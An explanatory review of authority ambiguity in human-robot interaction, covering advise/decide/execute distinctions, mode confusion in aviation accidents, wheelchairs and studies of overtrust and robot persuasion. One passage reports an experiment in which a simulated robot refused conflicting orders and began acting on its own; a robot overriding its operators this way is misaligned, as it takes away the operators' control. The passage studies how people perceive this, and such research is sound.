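# Authority ambiguity in human-robot interaction: do users know whether a robot is advising, deciding or executing?

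## What does it mean for a robot to advise, decide or execute?

Authority ambiguity in human-robot interaction occurs when a person does not know, or is mistaken about, what a robot may do at that moment without anyone's further consent. The robot might only be giving advice, making a choice that people then have to act on, or about to move. This ambiguity affects wheelchair users, surgeons, factory workers, people in partly automated cars and bystanders near a robot on the pavement. The research began in aviation, with pilots who had lost track of what their automation was doing.

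If the rider of a powered wheelchair is about to clip a doorpost, one design might beep, another might propose a detour and wait for the rider to approve it, and a third might steer round the post by itself. Similar chairs exist. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) lists one named Hephaestus, which tries to steer round obstacles automatically, and one from the University of Zaragoza, which offers the rider safe directions of travel. *CoNav Chair* (2025) describes a single chair with manual, autonomous and shared-control driving. In shared control, the person and the machine both act on the same motion at the same time.

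Now suppose the chair simply stops in front of the post. The stop could be a warning, in which case the rider can push the joystick again and carry on. It could also be a pause while the chair waits for consent to a detour, or the start of a manoeuvre, with the wheels about to turn. The rider feels the same jolt in all three cases but needs to respond differently to each.

The chair that How and colleagues built themselves is even harder to classify. A module between the joystick and the motors blocks any movement towards an obstacle, whatever the rider commands. If the chair stays blocked for about two seconds, a speaker plays a prompt such as "try turning left" and repeats it every five seconds. So the chair has full authority over braking but can only make suggestions about the route. A rider who assumes from the braking that the chair also steers will wait for it to turn instead of turning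 it themselves.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

To advise is to propose an option, to decide is to choose which option people or machines will take, and to execute is to carry it out. Authority is permission to make a choice or carry out an action without anyone's further consent. One robot may advise, decide and execute in any combination. A surgical robot that makes a cut the surgeon has chosen only executes. When a warehouse system chooses the next shelf and sends a person there, the system decides and the person executes.

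A machine can have permission to do something it is bad at, and it can do something it has no permission to do. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, which deals mainly with highly automated cars, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish authority, or permission, from ability, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means or skill, including resources such as time, to perceive a situation, select a suitable action and perform it. Control is actual influence over how the situation develops. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task goes right and to answer for it afterwards (how courts assign it is a separate matter). They also distinguish authority to control the vehicle from authority to change who controls it. In their normal driving example, the car could suggest a different division of the work, but only the driver could switch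 to it.

Their demand is that the four should fit together:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A party should be held responsible only for what it had the authority to influence, and it should have authority only over what it is able to do. Control should therefore lie with a party that has both the ability and the authority, and more control should bring more responsibility. The most extreme violation of these principles is when a machine does all the driving but the human still takes all the blame.

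Flemisch and colleagues knowingly broke the design ideal that authority should go only to whoever has the ability to use it. In their prototype, the car took over when a crash was imminent and the driver could not react in time. The driver could still override the car, despite no longer being able to handle the situation, because the law at the time required it.

This scheme is useful for thinking about ambiguity because control is the only one of the four that a person can watch. Authority is defined in the software and the manual, and ability depends on sensors whose limits rarely show from outside. The wheelchair rider sees the chair stop, which is control, and has to guess the other three.

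### Stages and levels of automation

Scales are the usual way to describe how much a machine does by itself. The best-known one goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) and has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that chooses and acts alone. The engineering society SAE has a shorter scale for cars, which *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises. Level 0 is no automation, at the middle levels the car steers and controls its speed under human supervision or hands control back when it needs help, and level 5 is full automation.

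*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the wheelchair of How and colleagues, the camera gathers depth data and the computer works out where the free space is, both without human help. The level is low for choosing a route, since the chair only suggests one, and lowest for carrying out a turn, since only the rider can do that. A single average level would not accurately describe any of these stages.

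A worse defect of the ten levels, for present purposes, is that users may be unable to tell some of them apart. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* explains the scale for farm robots. At level 4, the robot proposes an action and the human is free to accept it or choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead. Two chairs in the doorway, one at each level, might both announce a detour to the left, perhaps in the same recorded voice. If the rider says nothing, the level-4 chair stays where it is, but the level-6 chair starts to move because silence counts as approval at that level. A rider who has heard only that the chair is "semi-autonomous" cannot work out which will happen.

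A single number for autonomy can hide who may choose, who may veto and what happens if the user does nothing. Labels in words can hide the same things. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies of robots that use large language models, places robots on a scale from teleoperation (direct steering by a person at a distance) through semi-autonomy to full autonomy. Its teleoperation group can include setups in which a language model writes the robot's replies and an experimenter only approves or vetoes them, so these setups get the same label as a robot that a person steers directly.

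According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 recommends a finer description of medical equipment, based on four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. These come close to advising, deciding and executing. The same article then reduces the four functions to a single number on a six-grade scale for surgical robots. Such scales are convenient for comparing products and will probably remain in use. For hospitals, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for something more practical in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*: an explicit account of who started the task, who approved an escalation, who stepped in to rescue it and who stayed accountable.

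There is experimental evidence that the effects of automation depend on which stage of a task is automated, as well as how much. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task while the researchers assigned monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing to the human, the computer or both. Performance improved most when the computer did the implementing, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been doing the implementing recovered less well. These results come from a simulation, and in a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models of stages and levels may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. It seems safest to use stages and levels to describe what a machine may do, and to study separately how people understand it.

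### What the robot may do and what people believe it may do

Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), found four meanings of "robot autonomy" in the literature. The term can mean that a robot operates outside direct human control, that it follows orders that leave the individual steps open, or that it chooses how to pursue its goals and even whether to obey an order. It can also mean perceived autonomy, which is how autonomous a person takes the robot to be, regardless of how autonomous it actually is.

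They then showed that people's perception of a robot's obedience may not match its behavior. Ten students searched a room for boxes and solved multiplication problems while directing a robot by voice to find a good spot for transmitting data. The robot was a simulation shown on a screen, but the students believed it was real. In one condition it always followed orders. In the other it began searching on its own when time ran short, and it refused conflicting orders and explained why. Nine of the ten students gave an order that the robot refused. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated this robot higher for making its own decisions (7.8, against 3.8 for the obedient one). But they rated the two about the same for appearing to disobey (4.6 for the robot that could refuse orders and 4.7 for the one that could not).

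Schermerhorn and Scheutz interpret this as people accepting disobedience when it serves the team. They may be right, since the robot gave its reasons and got the data sent more often. But the obedient robot's score is odd under that interpretation. It suggests that some participants could not tell refusal from other kinds of trouble, though it is hard to say more with only ten people.

A wrong belief about the robot's role matters more when the person keeps acting on it. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, had 14 people steer a ground robot by remote control to identify targets. While the operator was concentrating hard, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot switched itself to returning to base. The battery icon turned orange, the mode display blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "return to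 base" appeared. Ten of the 14 kept trying to identify the target. Eye tracking showed that two of them had looked at both the new mode and the message, yet still had not understood after 50 seconds. Because the experimenters deliberately chose a difficult moment, ten in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

The table below compares a robot's actual authority over one action with the authority a person believes it has. For simplicity, it assumes that each power includes the ones before it, so a robot that decides also proposes, and a robot that executes has also decided.

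| Actual authority | Person believes it advises | Person believes it decides | Person believes it executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot advises; person decides and acts | Belief is correct | Person obeys a mere suggestion | Task is left undone |
| Robot decides; person acts | Person ignores a settled choice | Belief is correct | Choice is made, nobody acts |
| Robot decides and executes | Robot moves unexpectedly | Person and robot both act | Belief is correct |

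In two of the errors, nobody acts. A rider who waits for the chair to turn, when it is only advising the rider to turn, stays stuck at the doorpost. The failure is harder to spot when the robot has the authority to decide but a person must do the work, because the display shows a finished plan and everyone assumes the robot is carrying it out.

Two other mistakes occur when the robot is executing and the person doesn't realize it. A person who thinks the robot is only advising may put a hand where the arm is about to go, or leave a foot beside the wheel. A person who thinks it has only chosen the plan will start carrying out the plan too, so both end up doing the same job. How and colleagues mention a milder form of this overlap with CARMEN, a wheelchair that blends the rider's steering with its own. Riders with high cognitive ability did not become more efficient as others did, and may have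 been working against its help.

In the last two errors, the user confuses advice with a decision. A nurse who mistakes a robot's suggestion for a decision carries it out without weighing it, so nobody has really made the judgement. A warehouse picker who mistakes a decision for a suggestion goes to a different shelf, while the rest of the system operates as if the picker had gone to the assigned one.

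Flemisch and colleagues call it a control deficit when each party leaves control to the other, and a control surplus when both act as if they had it. In cars, they consider the deficit more dangerous, because a car that nobody is steering may crash, while a driver can usually take over if the automation pulls against them. That ranking depends on the machine. An industrial arm normally stays still when nobody is commanding it, and the main danger to a person beside it is unexpected movement.

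The table leaves out some cases. A robot may execute only what a person chose, and the person may wrongly expect it to correct a bad choice. Sometimes nobody holds authority. Mercier and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that has disconnected itself while the crew, unaware of this, are not flying. A person may also know that they don't know the robot's role. They are in a better position than anyone with a false belief about it, because they can ask or keep their distance.

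### Who is confused, and what researchers call it

The operator gives the robot commands and usually has training and a display. A passenger is inside or on top of the machine and may have no controls, though a wheelchair rider is both passenger and operator. A co-worker shares a task or a space with the robot. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out that the robot's autonomy partly determines whether the worker is operating equipment or cooperating with something more like a colleague. Bystanders have the least information. They have read no manual, may see the robot for only ten seconds, and cannot tell whether a raised hand counts as a command.

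The same robot can hold different authority relative to different people. Mercier and colleagues define authority as something an agent holds relative to another agent and over a particular resource, such as the steering. They prefer the word to "autonomy" because it lets them treat human and machine in the same way. In their grading, an agent may have access to the steering, may also have the right to take it from another agent, and at the strongest has a guarantee that the other cannot take it back. A robot might have to yield to its supervisor but to nobody else in the room. The 3 by 3 table therefore needs filling in once per person, and the same robot can belong in different cells for two people. *Distill* (2026) also describes users who saw a robot's autonomy similarly but differed in how much control they would give up.

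Designers often assume a single user. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) criticises this assumption and calls for interfaces to show who can command, approve and interrupt. It adds that an approval should specify what is being approved. Otherwise, a nod at the doorpost might cover one detour or every detour until the rider gets home.

"Authority ambiguity" is not a settled term, so anyone searching for research on it needs to try several others. The largest body of work uses "mode confusion". A mode is a state in which a machine follows one set of rules about what it does and how it treats commands, and mode confusion is, roughly, a mismatch between the machine's behaviour and the user's mental model of how it behaves. Other studies use "mode awareness", "control authority" or "shared control". *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive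 Automation* uses "invocation authority" for the power to manage when automation takes over a function, which is close to what Flemisch and colleagues mean by authority to change control. Research on fleets makes similar distinctions about authority between robots. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates a robot's right to request something from another robot from any right to command it. Searching for "ambiguity" mostly finds work on other topics, because in robotics the word tends to mean an unclear instruction, as in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), where a person asks for the apple and there are several apples.

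## How do people lose track of the authority a robot holds?

People usually lose track of a machine's authority when it changes mode without their noticing, or when it has a mode they never knew about. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues identified six design features that make this more likely: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects (listed in Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*).

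Most of the evidence comes from airliners. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on pilots' reports, surveys and simulator studies. They concluded that automation is most likely to surprise people when it acts without a command immediately beforehand, when users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. In one simulator experiment from this research, 20 airline pilots had to abort a take-off, and 65% of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off to take full manual control.

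### Mode changes that nobody ordered

Early autopilots changed mode only on a pilot's command. Later ones also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting it into a dangerous state. These are called indirect mode changes, and ground robots make them too.

Rolland, an experimental wheelchair from Bremen that Bredereke and Lankenau analysed, lets its rider steer with a joystick until an obstacle is in the way. Software then takes over and steers round it. The rider hasn't asked for this and may not notice. A rider who doesn't notice would probably leave the joystick where it was, and the chair would carry on in the wrong direction after passing the obstacle. To prevent this, the software turns the chair back to its original heading if the joystick has not moved. This helps riders who missed the mode change, but it also gives the joystick a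 second meaning, since pushing it forward normally drives the chair the way it is facing.

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) used an eye tracker to switch steering between the driver and the automation in a driving simulator. In one condition, the automation steered while the driver watched the road and handed the steering back once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. A bar on the simulated dashboard turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the handover, but by then the driver was looking away from it, at a stack of CDs to the right of the steering wheel. In the reverse condition, where the automation took over from distracted drivers, the largest deviations from the lane centre were smaller. The 31 participants had read how each condition worked, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have been confused without an explanation.

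### One input with two meanings: the Strasbourg crash

A mode error occurs when a user takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that such errors require both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg. Its autopilot could descend in either of two modes. In flight path angle mode, the pilots set a slope in degrees. In vertical speed mode, they set a rate of descent in feet per minute. Both settings used the same display, and according to Bredereke and Lankenau it read "3.3", which in vertical speed mode meant 3,300 feet per minute. (Accounts differ on whether it showed "3.3" or "33" in that mode.)

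The crew had intended a slope of 3.3 degrees, which is a much gentler descent. The rate of descent on a slope is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 170 knots, which is about 17,200 feet per minute, this gives:

17,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 1,000 feet per minute

Air traffic control had asked for a last-minute correction to the flight path, which probably kept the crew busy. It was dark and the weather was poor, so they couldn't see the ground. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. Two miles further on, where it should have been at 4,300 feet, it hit Mont Sainte-Odile at 2,620 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, that drop takes about 43 seconds, so the crew had little time. The crash killed 87 people.

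Nobody knows for certain how the setting came about. The captain may have forgotten to change the mode, or may have meant to use vertical speed and dialled 3.3 out of habit because that was the number in the approach briefing. The captain may also have changed the mode without the control unit registering it. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the investigators did not rule out such a failure, but thought that the design of the controls could have contributed in any case. In the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation criticised the control for making mix-ups more likely and the symbols on the main flight display for doing too little to reveal them. It recommended that the display also show the target value.

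Strasbourg was a case of mode confusion without authority ambiguity. The crew knew the autopilot was carrying out the descent, but were probably wrong about which descent they had ordered. A control on a robot that has two meanings could easily produce both problems. Suppose a button on a wheelchair meant "move forward a metre" in one mode and "drive to the kitchen" in another. A rider who thought the chair was in the first mode when it was in the second would give it far more authority than they intended.

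Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether other pilots would notice such a mix-up. Twelve working airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, which caused a steep descent. Ten of the 12 failed to detect it before the aircraft had strayed significantly from the glide path, even though they had a head-up display as well as the ordinary instruments. The study shows how hard the wrong mode is to notice, but it doesn't measure how often pilots select it, because the experimenter made the change.

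### Hidden limits and side effects: the MD-88 event

Some limits on a user's authority stay hidden until the machine blocks a command. The Rolland wheelchair passes on the rider's joystick commands only if they are harmless, and stops if it is about to hit something. When the chair turns, its back swings out and may come close to an object behind the rider, so the chair stops even though the way ahead looks clear. A rider who believed they were in full control could easily mistake this for a fault.

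A pilot in UC San Diego's *A Second Interview Excerpt* described a similar problem in an airliner. Pushing a knob orders a climb managed by the flight computer, but this works only if the computer is also managing the aircraft's course. If the pilot has set the heading by hand, pulling the knob works instead. The pilot sometimes forgot having set the heading by hand, pushed the knob, and wondered thirty seconds later why the aircraft was not climbing.

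Side effects are harder to anticipate, because the command does what the user wanted but also does something else. In Cabrall and colleagues' simulator, the physical steering wheel did not follow the automation's steering. When a driver regained control, the simulated car's steering jumped to whatever angle the physical wheel was at.

The best-known side effect, which researchers call "kill-the-capture", appeared in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells it from Palmer's original report. One setting on this autopilot determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or airspeed. A separate setting, altitude capture, determines whether the climb will stop at a chosen altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot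 enters a levelling-off mode by itself and disarms the capture, because that mode is now supposed to stop the climb at the chosen altitude.

The crew had just broken off a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| What happened | Climb mode | Altitude capture | Would the climb stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes |
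| Passing 4,000 feet, captain switches to climbing at a set airspeed | Airspeed | Armed | Yes |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins to level off | Levelling off | Disarmed | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Disarmed | No |

After the last step, the autopilot no longer had an altitude to stop at, and the captain was relying on it to end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the button to hold the altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there might have been another aircraft in a real flight.

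The capture had armed, contrary to the captain's explanation, but turning the wheel had then cancelled it. A pilot who accepts that explanation will check the arming more carefully next time, which won't stop the wheel from cancelling the capture.

The event illustrates several of Leveson's features. The levelling-off mode began without an order. The wheel behaved inconsistently, since a moment earlier the same movement would only have changed the rate of climb. Feedback was also poor. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from one window of the mode display. People can be slow to notice when an indication disappears. In the experiment with the aborted take-off, some pilots took several minutes to realise that the glide slope indication had vanished from a display they were looking at.

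### When the user forgets or is busy

Leveson's six features all belong to the machine, but people can lose track of a well-designed machine too. Bredereke and Lankenau list memory lapses as one of four causes of mode confusion. People form a simplified mental model of a machine for the task at hand instead of keeping a complete one in mind all the time, and when they return to the task after a pause, they have to remember which mode the machine is in. A wheelchair rider might switch to autonomous driving, stop to talk to a neighbour, and then push the joystick, forgetting that the chair still has its own route to follow.

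Rushby modelled such lapses with an imaginary pilot who sometimes misremembered whether altitude capture was armed. In a corrected version of the MD-88 logic, the lapses never led the pilot to mispredict the result of an action, provided that a light showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before each action. Real pilots may be less disciplined, and the one in the UC San Diego interview admitted, "I don't always look."

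Other tasks also compete for attention. The more trouble there is, or the faster things happen, the more a crew has to monitor and communicate, in addition to any work the automation itself creates. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. The late correction at Strasbourg may have increased the crew's workload in this way.

Supervising several robots divides attention further. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused the simulation to ask how many drones had stopped flying automatically, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. Average scores fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. The larger fleets also had more GPS errors, which may have contributed to the drop.

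### Why the surprise comes late

Users can't tell that their mental model of a machine is wrong while its visible behaviour still matches what they expect. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with an abstract machine that has four modes and a user who knows about only three. The user gives the inputs a, b, a and a, and expects the responses x, y, z and x, but the machine responds with x, y, z and z. The second input put the machine into the unknown mode, but the second and third responses were still the expected ones, so the user notices the mismatch only at the fourth and may well blame the fourth input.

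According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover a mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays. This can leave too little time to recover. An aircraft climbing towards 5,000 feet looks the same whether or not it will stop there. The MD-88 was climbing at 4,000 feet per minute, so its crew had about 15 seconds between the captain's adjustment and the missed altitude. At Strasbourg, seeing the mountain would have shown the crew their mistake, but they could not see it.

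Expectations can delay the discovery further. Hourizi and Johnson, whose work Bredereke and Lankenau summarise, argue that automation surprises involve more than a slip of perception, because people who believe a machine is in a certain mode selectively notice the signs that confirm it.

Both aviation cases had plenty of such signs. A crew that expects a 3.3-degree descent sees the digits it dialled and feels the aircraft go down. A captain who expects to level off at 5,000 feet sees the altimeter approaching 5,000. These signs fit the actual mode as well as the expected one. To find the mistake, either crew would have had to ask what would look different if they were wrong, and look for a small symbol or an empty window.

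Johnson and Pritchett's result is consistent with confirmation bias, but the pilots might also have missed the steep descent because they weren't looking at the right instrument. Two robot operators in Mercier and colleagues' experiment looked at the new mode without understanding it. This is better evidence that looking is not enough, though they were under pressure.

### Careless users or impossible designs?

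*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, after accidents in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, people blame unreliable individuals and tend to look no further for causes. Woods and Sarter heard similar explanations from designers, who said that the system had "performed as designed" or complained of "erratic" human behaviour.

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) argues that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. He and his colleagues compared simple models that a pilot might plausibly have with the autopilots of the MD-88, the A320 and the Boeing 737. In each case, they found the sequences that had led to reported surprises. The autopilots' behaviour depended on changes that pilots could not see at the interface, so even a careful pilot could not keep track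 of them.

Rushby's explanation of the MD-88 event is much more convincing than carelessness. In the steps listed in UC San Diego's *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looks at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changes while the pilot's hand is moving, and nobody can read a display and stop their hand in a tenth of a second.

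This is probably too strong as a general claim. Rushby and his colleagues chose the mental models themselves, and the failure of one simple model does not show that every plausible model would fail. People also form wrong beliefs about simple rules. Lankenau, who knew Rolland well and had seen its source code, wrongly believed that the chair's steering returned to straight ahead whenever the chair stood still. Correcting his belief resolved the problem without any change to the chair.

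Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, distinguishes inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the state of the automation, and argues that they need different remedies. Training can correct a mental model, but a pilot can't learn from it which mode is active now. What people learn in training also may not last. Rushby describes Denis Javaux's theory that experience simplifies people's mental models, because they forget rules that seldom apply and merge rules that resemble each other. Pilots could forget the kill-the-capture rule or merge it with another, since it matters for only a few seconds of a climb and the wheel just changes the rate the rest of the time.

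Pilots would therefore have to practise such rules regularly and in realistic conditions. In the experiment with the aborted take-off, 15% of the pilots could describe what the automation had been doing but had failed to apply that knowledge during the take-off. However, more practice costs money, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that they already had too little time to train pilots on the systems.

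Redesign can remove a troublesome rule, but it can also have side effects. Leveson and Palmer proposed that the MD-88's altitude capture should stay armed until the aircraft reached the chosen altitude, so that a late turn of the wheel would no longer cancel it. They warned that this change might interfere with the autopilot's other functions. When Rushby checked the proposal in a simplified model of the autopilot, he found that a pilot who told the autopilot to hold its current altitude during a climb would now disarm the capture without realising it. He had to make two further changes before the autopilot's behaviour matched the pilot's mental model.

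## When does a robot's advice work as a decision?

A robot authorized only to advise can end up making the decision, without any change of mode, if its user accepts whatever it proposes. The user still has the right to refuse but no longer exercises it.

A robot's advice can work as a decision when the user is unable or unlikely to question it. For example, a wheelchair's speaker might tell the rider to "try turning left". A rider with a queue of people behind them has no time to think of another route. One who can't see round the corner has no information to weigh against the prompt, and one who has recently scraped a few doorposts may trust the speaker more than their own eyes. If the last fifty prompts were good, the rider may start turning before the next one has finished. A firm prompt that keeps repeating can also sound like an order.

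Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when it is correct. This can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). Accepting a lot of advice is not a bias in itself, because a sensible user will nearly always agree with a robot that is nearly always right.

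### People who did not see a choice

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that had already made a mistake. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

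All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it go wrong minutes earlier. With some smaller variations, the total came to 42. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 who had seen a failure followed the robot or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. (Robinette's own count, in R&D World, differs by one: 37 followed, two waited with the robot and three took the marked exit.)

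Following the robot wasn't obviously a mistake, because it was pointing to a real exit and a guide robot might well know where the fire is. One variation tested bad advice better, because the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Most people still did not leave by the door they knew, and according to Gizmodo, two of them squeezed past the furniture. But only a handful of people took part in that variation, and obvious errors during the emergency did make some participants question the robot. The main result is that people followed the robot despite an earlier error, which is different from following advice they could see was bad.

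Many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have realised they had a choice. If so, the robot's advice worked as a decision because the robot was the most visible thing in the corridor. Other explanations are possible. Some participants thought the smoke was part of the experiment and felt in no real danger, and the researchers also wondered whether the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure.

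The same team had got a very different result online. People steered through a simulated building against a countdown and were told they would survive only if they got out in time. A single failure by the robot halved the share who chose to follow it again. When only a one-dollar bonus was at stake, the share fell by 30%. Many in the bonus version said they no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because poor guidance seemed better than none.

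Following a robot is weak evidence of trusting it. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by another group in which a robot outside a locked dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the evacuation team's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The team's own experiment suggests that telling people about a malfunction may not be enough. An experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and some still followed it later.

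### Robots in charge

People may also give up a decision knowingly. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each participant worked under three arrangements for assigning the tasks, and the robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

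| Who assigned the tasks | Average scheduling time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant chose their own; robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Letting the robot assign every task saved nearly six minutes a round, mostly on scheduling. The researchers had expected people to prefer partial control, but participants were most eager to work with the robot again when it had full control. One called planning for three workers "a headache". But another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let a person override it.

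The robot used a scheduling program that produced near-optimal plans, so the experiment shows that people will hand a chore to a machine that does it well, but it can't show whether they would have noticed a bad schedule. The participants were also students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, and none of them risked losing a job to the robot.

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that people resisted a robot in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the researchers gave 32 people memory tasks and puzzles hard enough to make help tempting. Participants gave an initial answer, heard a suggestion from the humanoid robot Pepper, and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper acted as the experimenter and met them alone in the room. For the others, Saunderson ran the session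 and introduced Pepper as a helper.

Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, measured by how far it influenced the final answers. As the experimenter, it was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women, though with 16 people in each group the difference between the sexes could easily be chance. Offers of a reward also worked better than threats of a penalty. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or a threat to their autonomy.

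University of Toronto Engineering's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports Saunderson's advice that designers present social robots as collaborative peers. That makes sense if the aim is to persuade people to do something good for them. If the aim is for people to keep making their own decisions, the finding is a reason for caution about friendly robots, because a robot that nobody thinks of as in charge may sway more decisions than one that acts like a boss.

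### Compliance without perceived authority

A robot's manner can influence people without making the robot seem more authoritative. For *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues first interviewed 11 researchers who had operated robots that participants believed were autonomous. The researchers had learned to limit a robot's conversation, time its replies evenly and keep its movements regular so that nobody would suspect a human operator. Chang and colleagues instead had their robot chat freely, reply after irregular delays, move unevenly and comment on things it wasn't facing. They hoped this would suggest unusual abilities or a hidden human operator, and so give the robot authority of its own.

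The analysis covered 942 people in Taiwan, who watched videos of Pepper as a museum guide behaving either in this way or conventionally. They imagined themselves as the visitor and answered yes or no to four requests: to fill in a questionnaire, walk with the robot to its charger, donate 1,000 yen and listen to an advertisement.

People who saw the chattier robot agreed to slightly more requests, 3.53 out of four against 3.42. But they reported feeling less "presence of an authority in the room", 3.87 against 4.09. Both differences are statistically significant and very small, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation between people. (The counts for the separate requests add up to slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, with about the same gap.)

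Chang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the question about authority measured the museum's authority as well as the robot's. They also consider that the robot may simply have been better company. Results for the separate requests support this second explanation, because more than half of the gap came from the advertisement, which 99% agreed to hear from the chattier robot and 92% from the other. People may just have been more willing to listen to a robot that talked well.

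The result also doesn't show that authority is irrelevant, since people who saw the robot as more authoritative agreed to slightly more requests. The chattier robot lost a little compliance by seeming less authoritative but gained more in some other way. Participants only clicked in response to a video, and nobody handed over any money.

Conversely, a robot can act like a boss without gaining influence. In their review *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) treat authority as power that people accept, and dominance as a controlling style that often brings a robot no more influence. In one experiment they cite, people who watched a dominant robot on video found it less trustworthy than a submissive one.

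### Why the findings conflict

Reviews of this research find no consistent pattern. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the results on robot authority "mixed". In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) list studies in which people conformed to a group of robots and others in which they did not.

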